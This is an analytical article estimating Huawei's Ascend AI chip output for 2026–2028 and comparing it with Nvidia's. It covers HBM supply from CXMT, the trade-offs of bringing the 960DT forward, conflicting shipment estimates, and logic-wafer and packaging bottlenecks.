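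At $4,000 a stack, the eight stacks in one 960DT would cost $32,000, while Epoch AI guesses that a complete 950DT sells for about $20,000. At these prices, smuggling can keep some production going, but it is a very expensive way to equip hundreds of thousands of chips. The high price also gives CXMT a stronger reason to make HBM than it had in June, when Wang and colleagues compared the margins.

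### What one 960DT takes from the supply

The 960DT has 288 GB of memory, three times as much as the 950DT that Huawei is expected to build in 2026. Together, 240,000 of those 950DTs contain 23 million GB. The table shows what Huawei could make with that much memory if it used it all for one type of chip. The speeds are as announced.

| Chip | Memory per chip (GB) | Number of chips | Total FP8 speed (PFLOPS) | Total memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
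|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT, smaller version | 96 | 240,000 | 240,000 | 960,000 |
| 950DT, larger version | 144 | 160,000 | 160,000 | 640,000 |
| 960DT | 288 | 80,000 | 160,000 | 768,000 |
| 970 | 288 | 80,000 | 320,000 | 1,152,000 |

With a fixed supply of memory, making 960DTs instead of the lower-memory 950DT cuts total computing power by a third, because each 960DT uses as much memory as three of those chips but computes only as fast as two. Total bandwidth falls by a fifth. Replacing the 144 GB 950DT leaves total computing power unchanged, because the 960DT has twice the speed and twice the memory, while total bandwidth rises by a fifth.

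Real losses would probably be larger. The assembly yields assumed earlier (87% for the 950DT and 77% for the 960DT) would reduce the 80,000 chips to about 71,000. If the 960DT also needs twelve-layer stacks while the small 950DT uses eight-layer ones, lower stacking yields would reduce the number to about 59,000. Total computing power would then be half that of the 950DTs.

Bringing the 960DT forward therefore gives customers a better chip sooner, but it does not increase China's computing power while memory is the limit, and may even reduce it. CXMT is still expanding. If its HBM capacity grows evenly between the year-end figures, it would start about 23,000 wafers a month for chips finished in the first quarter of 2027 and about 41,000 a month for those finished in the fourth. Huawei would then have little more than half as much domestic HBM at the new launch date as at the old one.

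Huawei still has good reasons to make the change. A model that needs 2,880 GB fits on 10 960DTs instead of 30 small 950DTs, so less data has to cross the network. The 960DT also uses less logic silicon in this example. Building 80,000 of the 960DT, at four logic dies each, takes 320,000 dies, while building 240,000 of the 950DT, at two each, takes 480,000. At 50 good dies per wafer, Huawei saves 3,200 wafers, enough for about a million phone chips.

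Huawei could also sell a 960DT with less memory, as it did with the 950DT. Eight stacks of 24 GB would give the chip 192 GB. The same supply would be enough for 120,000 chips, with the same total computing power as the 240,000 small 950DTs. The 970 has even less memory per unit of computing, because it doubles the 960DT's speed without adding memory. As Epoch AI points out, using less memory per unit of computing requires more logic silicon for each stack, so the limit could move from CXMT's output to SMIC's.

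### Is Chinese memory fast enough for the 960DT?

The 960DT has eight stacks and needs 1.2 terabytes per second from each, the normal speed of HBM3E. But Reuters reports, citing a person familiar with the tests, that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. The HBM3 standard allows about 0.82 terabytes per second. Eight stacks at that speed would provide 6.6 terabytes per second, about a third less than Huawei has announced, and reading 100 GB of weights would take 15 milliseconds instead of 10. Even the 950DT needs 1 terabyte per second per stack, more than standard HBM3 provides.

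Huawei has not said how many memory stacks the 960DT has. Twelve would solve the problem in theory, because twelve eight-layer stacks of 24 GB each hold exactly 288 GB and deliver 9.8 terabytes per second at HBM3 speed. But the package would be larger and harder to assemble. It would have sixteen parts to attach (four logic dies and twelve stacks) instead of twelve, which would lower the packaging yield from 77% to about 70% at the success rate assumed earlier.

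Another way to get more bandwidth from slow memory is to widen its connection. Huawei will present a custom HBM design at ISSCC, a chip conference, in February 2027. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) describes a 4,096-bit interface, twice as wide as HBM4's. すまほん!! found the paper in the conference's draft programme (*米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計*, 2026). HBM3 and HBM3E have 1,024 data lines, so each line has to carry 9.4 gigabits per second for a stack to reach 1.2 terabytes per second. With 4,096 lines, each would need to carry only 2.3 gigabits per second, which older memory technology can easily do.

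Huawei joins the design's five layers by hybrid bonding of whole wafers. This method provides the many connections a wide interface needs, but it prevents Huawei from removing bad dies before bonding. If 90% of the dies in each layer were good, 59% of the stacks would work. At the 30% reported for CXMT's wafers, only about 0.2% would work (0.3⁵), although spare circuits could make some of the others usable. Conference papers of this kind usually describe test chips, and Huawei would need a much more mature memory process to produce such stacks in quantity.

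Huawei seems to be counting on foreign memory for the first 960DTs. According to Stan, it has told some customers that the chip will mostly use HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. Both Korean companies say they comply with the export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. The report relies on unnamed smugglers, customers and people familiar with the supply chain, and gives no quantities. If it is correct, Huawei can meet the 960DT's speed and early date, but the number it delivers in 2027 will depend partly on how much HBM its customers can obtain despite the export rules.

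## How many Ascend chips can Huawei deliver, and how does that compare with demand?

Huawei can already sell more Ascend chips than it can make. At the September conference, Eric Xu told journalists that Ascend's success with Chinese model developers would depend more on how much Huawei can supply than on how hard it pushes. He said 现在能产多少就供多少 ("we now supply as many as can be produced"), according to the transcript in Huxiu's *华为发布Peerium计算架构与灵衢总线，昇腾芯片中国市场占有率超英伟达* (2026). He added that Ascend was still far from meeting domestic demand, so only a few foreign customers get small quantities. Xu expects AI chip supply and demand to balance around 2029 worldwide, and somewhat later in China.

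### Prices and orders

Prices and orders support Xu's claim of a shortage, though sellers like to appear sold out. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60% shortly before the conference, and the shortage persisted. The increase alone would be weak evidence, because memory had also become more expensive. Epoch AI had guessed a price of about $20,000, at which the 950DT offered as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. If that was the old price, the new one is $32,000, and the 950DT now offers about five eighths as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300. Chinese customers pay it partly because they cannot buy the B300 directly.

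The Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times. That is half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI thinks Huawei can make in 2026. Huawei is also deploying the 256,000-card cluster described earlier. If the two projects are separate and both use the 950DT, together they need more chips than the year's estimated output.

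Liao Heng, chief scientist at HiSilicon, expects six or seven Chinese laboratories to be training models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters within two years, each on a cluster of roughly 200,000 chips. Together they would need 1.2 to 1.4 million chips. Liao has an interest in forecasting high demand, but the cluster size is consistent with the orders.

Revenue gives a lower estimate of demand. In May, Arámburo reported for Reuters, citing the Financial Times, that Huawei's AI chip revenue was expected to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders already received. That averages only $8,000 per chip for 1.5 million chips. The 320,000 950DTs alone would bring in $6.4 billion at $20,000 each, leaving an average of less than $5,000 for each of the others. Either Huawei had not yet sold the whole year's output by May, or it expected to deliver fewer than 1.5 million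 chips.

American chips compete for some of the same customers. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the US government approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. If each is about as fast as an H100, together they have as much peak computing power as all the Ascends that Epoch AI expects for 2026. But approved chips may not be delivered, and Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has struggled to find a product that satisfies both American export rules and Chinese regulators. Xu believes that Ascend has overtaken Nvidia in China, based on what Huawei can count, but admits that Nvidia's share is hard to measure. In June, after those approvals, Rui Ma of the research firm Tech Buzz China still saw demand for AI chips in China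 exceeding supply, according to Macau Daily Times.

### Dies, packages and shipments

Published estimates of Ascend output differ partly because some count dies and others count units. Huawei plans to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, according to *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a 2025 Bloomberg report carried by Gulf News. The Wall Street Journal, as cited by Epoch AI, reports that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million units that year. Each Ascend 910C or 950 contains two logic dies, so 1.6 million dies are enough for at most 800,000 of these chips, just over half the Journal's figure.

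Estimates for 2025 differ by more than the units they use. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a September 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected Huawei to ship 805,000 packages that year, including 653,000 910Cs. Bloomberg's sources described 600,000 910Cs in 2026 as roughly double the 2025 level, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Patel and colleagues reject a reported figure of 200,000, probably Kessler's, because SMIC could exceed it with a small part of its capacity and Huawei also had a large stock of TSMC dies.

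Two insiders told journalists in March that Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, with full-scale shipments starting in the second half of the year (RTHK, 2026).

| Year | Source | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Kessler | at most 200,000 | Chips made |
| 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Packages shipped (forecast) |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 800,000 | Packages made |
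| 2026 | Gulf News | up to 1.6 million | Dies made (plan) |
| 2026 | RTHK | 750,000 | 950PR packages shipped (plan) |
| 2026 | Wall Street Journal | 1.5 million | Units shipped (Huawei's expectation) |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 1.5 million | Packages made |
| 2026 | Patel and colleagues | 250,000 to 300,000 | 910C packages possible with CXMT's HBM alone |

The matching figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Epoch AI takes much of its data from SemiAnalysis, so its 2025 figure of 800,000 does little to confirm the 805,000. For 2026, Epoch cites the Journal's 1.5 million in support of its own estimate, but half of Epoch's estimate is the 750,000 950PRs that Huawei reportedly planned to ship. If Huawei misses its plan, both 2026 figures are too high.

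Huawei may well miss its 2026 target. Xu said in September, with three and a half months of the year left, that not many 950PRs had reached the market (目前上市量不算大). Huawei has delivered more than 1,000 SuperPoDs with the 910C, which contain at least 384,000 chips in total. That is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate for the 910C, but it covers deliveries up to September 2026, so it doesn't show how many 910Cs Huawei made in 2025.

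Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They ruled out slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei then built the 950PR around it. Epoch AI's estimate excluding the 950PR is 750,000 chips, so the prediction has held up well for chips with HBM.

### From 1.5 million chips to 4% of Nvidia's output

Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's FP8 speed by the H100's 1,979 TFLOPS. For the 910C, it compares 16-bit speeds instead, using 989 TFLOPS for the H100. The table repeats the conversion with Huawei's announced speeds.

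| Chip | Number in 2026 | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 162,000 |
| All | 1,500,000 | 0.59 | 880,000 |

The total matches Epoch AI's result. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's 2026 output at 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei therefore makes a quarter as many chips, each about 15% as fast as the average Nvidia chip, and their total computing power is 3.8% of Nvidia's. At the edges of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's share is at most 6%.

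The announced speeds are somewhat high. If all the 950PRs were the slower version in the Atlas 350 card, which runs at 0.80 PFLOPS instead of 1, the total would fall to about 805,000. The old 910C provides nearly two fifths of the computing power, and Huawei is running out of foreign memory for it.

For later years, Epoch AI calculates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, leaving out the foreign stockpile, smuggled memory and every chip that uses slower memory. Only 240,000 of the 2026 chips meet this condition, or about 121,000 H100-equivalents, which is half a percent of Nvidia's output. By 2028, Huawei's output on this measure grows eightfold to just under a million H100-equivalents, but that is still only around 1% of Nvidia's, which approaches a hundred million.

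Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so it produces nearly 200 times as much computing power. By 2028, the HBM ratio would fall to 11 because CXMT makes more HBM, but the ratio of computing power per gigabyte would rise to 9 because Nvidia's chips improve faster. Nvidia would then still produce about 100 times as much computing power as Huawei.

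The second factor for 2028 is uncertain because reports of the memory in Nvidia's Rubin Ultra range from 192 GB to a terabyte. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB and a speed of 38 PFLOPS in FP4. If each chip needs more HBM than that, Nvidia could build fewer of them.

Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on computing power. Epoch AI estimates that, with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's total bandwidth would equal 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. Including all 1.5 million of Huawei's 2026 chips raises that year's figure to 5–6%, compared with 3.8% for computing power.

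### What does an earlier 960DT change?

Epoch AI made this forecast before Huawei brought the 960 forward, but its 2028 results appear to assume that Huawei will mainly be making 960s that year, so the earlier date mostly affects 2027. Epoch AI estimates that ten times Huawei's domestic HBM supply for 2028 would be worth just over $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte. This implies a domestic supply of about 270 million GB, enough for 940,000 chips with 288 GB each. At the 960DT's speed, those chips would provide 950,000 H100-equivalents, in line with the forecast.

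Huawei would have about 92 million GB of domestic HBM for chips finished in 2027 if CXMT's capacity grows evenly through the year and its yields stay at the 2026 level. That would be enough for 960,000 950DTs with 96 GB each, or 490,000 H100-equivalents. If Huawei used all of it for 960DTs instead, it could make 320,000 chips, or 320,000 H100-equivalents. Splitting the memory evenly between the two would give about 410,000 H100-equivalents. Switching early to the 960DT could therefore reduce Huawei's 2027 computing power from Chinese HBM by up to a third, unless supplies of wafers and memory grow faster than forecast.

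Bringing the 970 forward would instead raise Huawei's output of computing power, because the chip has the same 288 GB of memory as the 960DT and twice the speed. Making only 970s in 2028 would nearly double that year's output, to about 2% of Nvidia's. But Huawei has not moved the 970's release date, and if the chip arrives late in 2028, it can add little before 2029.

The September announcement may affect output more through the 960PR. Epoch AI had seen no sign of further chips without HBM in Huawei's roadmap. Huawei has since announced a second PR chip, the 960PR, but has not said what memory it uses. If it also uses no HBM, a large part of Huawei's production can keep growing without depending on CXMT's HBM lines. Even the existing 950PR, at 750,000 units a year, would add 379,000 H100-equivalents in 2027, more than Huawei could add by using all its Chinese HBM to make 960DTs.

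### Which input runs out first?

Epoch AI assumes that HBM limits Ascend production throughout, and notes that its figures are upper limits if logic or packaging runs short first. To test this assumption, the table shows how many SMIC wafers Huawei would need to make all the chips its memory supply allows. The calculation uses the assembly yields assumed earlier, with 50 good 400 mm² dies per wafer in the middle case and 19 in the worse one. It also uses an assumed output of 750,000 950PRs a year from 2027 on.

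| Year | Chips | Wafers per month, middle case | Wafers per month, worse case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.07 million 950s (PR and DT) | 4,100 | 10,800 |
| 2027 | 320,000 960DTs, 750,000 950PRs | 5,600 | 14,900 |
| 2028 | 940,000 960DTs, 750,000 950PRs | 11,000 | 29,000 |
| 2028 | 940,000 970s, 750,000 950PRs | 18,100 | 47,600 |

Huawei's other products need wafers too. It has shipped 100 million Kirin devices since 2023, or roughly 32 million a year. Making chips for that many devices would take another 8,500 wafers a month in the middle case and 11,800 in the worse one.

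In 2026, Ascend and Kirin together need 12,600 wafers a month in the middle case. That is below even the lowest estimate of China's advanced capacity, Nikkei's figure of just under 20,000, and about a fifth of the 60,000 that Patel and colleagues forecast for SMIC. In this case, HBM limits 950DT production. In the worse case, Ascend and Kirin need 22,600 wafers a month, which exceeds Nikkei's figure, and logic capacity runs short as well.

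The 950PR's slow start suggests that memory may not be the only limit on Huawei's output. The chip uses no HBM and accounted for most of the orders reported in May, so if logic dies were plentiful, Huawei should have been able to supply it in quantity by September. The slow start may only reflect the months it takes to turn wafers into finished cards, but poor yields at SMIC or a shortage of packaging would have the same effect. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Chinese factories can barely keep up with the orders, which also suggests a problem beyond memory. When journalists asked which steps limit production, Xu named none of Huawei's own and said only that China's bottlenecks were much the same as the world's.

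By 2027, the stockpile of foreign HBM will be gone, and chips for training will depend on HBM from CXMT, XMC and smugglers. HBM will most likely be what limits production that year. Chinese memory makers can supply enough for 320,000 960DTs, which need only about 2,800 logic wafers a month. Logic capacity would run out first only if it stayed near Nikkei's figure and yields were poor.

In 2028, memory supply roughly triples, and demand for logic dies grows with it. For the same amount of memory, a 970 needs about seven logic dies, while a 960DT needs four. If all its Ascend chips were 970s, Huawei would need about 27,000 wafers a month in the middle case, including those for phones. SMIC can supply that if its capacity comes anywhere near the 80,000 that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2027, but not if it stays below 20,000. Total capacity may also matter less than the share that can run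 the newer N+4 process, which SMIC will have only just introduced, if at all.

Packaging is harder to assess as a limit because Epoch AI gives no figure for packaging capacity. The HBM-equipped chips of 2026 contain about 1.4 billion mm² of logic and memory to mount on interposers. Making 940,000 Ascend 970s would require mounting about two and a half times that area, in packages that are larger and more likely to fail. Packaging could therefore limit output in 2028 even if wafers and memory both arrive as planned.

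### Could Huawei do better?

Some forecasts are far more favourable to Huawei. Nvidia told the US government in 2025 that Huawei had "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand" because of its stockpile and SMIC's growing capacity, according to The Wire China. Nvidia was asking for permission to sell to China at the time, and it gave no date and did not account for the difference in performance between the two companies' chips. The investment research firm Bernstein, which has no such stake, expects China's supply of AI chips to outgrow domestic demand, as Zuhair reports. Morgan Stanley expects a Chinese market of $67 billion in 2030, with domestic companies supplying 86% of it. The Bernstein and Morgan Stanley forecasts compare Chinese supply with Chinese demand, so they can be correct even if Huawei remains far behind Nvidia.

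The case for rapid growth is strongest for logic production. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer two years after buying almost none. They calculated that Huawei could make more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had unlimited HBM. Growth in logic production would help most with chips that do not need HBM.

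HBM production may also grow faster than expected. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI assumes China processes two million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, at least 12 times its domestic output in 2028. This would be less than a fifth of Nvidia's 2028 output, but it could meet much of China's demand.

Better systems and software would get more work out of the same chips. Morgan Stanley's Charlie Chan argues that advanced packaging, optical networks and joint design of hardware and software are already narrowing the effective gap. Changing only the model-serving software on one Nvidia system raised output per chip from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens per second, according to measurements cited by Epoch AI.

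Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so it has more room to improve. Liao says that models have become so complex over the past 18 months that leading laboratories now write much of their low-level code in new languages, which makes them less dependent on Nvidia's CUDA programming system. Epoch AI sees a possible feedback loop in which laboratories short of chips optimise their code for Ascend and show Huawei what to fix.

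Using the chips better can close only part of the gap with Nvidia, however. The rise in utilisation that Huawei attributes to UnifiedBus, from 20 to 35%, would increase the useful work of its 2026 chips by 75%. That would be like raising Huawei's output from 3.8% to 6.7% of Nvidia's, if Nvidia's customers made no progress of their own. Even if every Ascend ran at its full peak speed and Nvidia's chips ran at 35% of theirs, Huawei's 2026 output would do only about 11% as much work. For customers in China who cannot get enough chips of any kind, though, a 75% gain would be equivalent to another 1.1 million Ascends.
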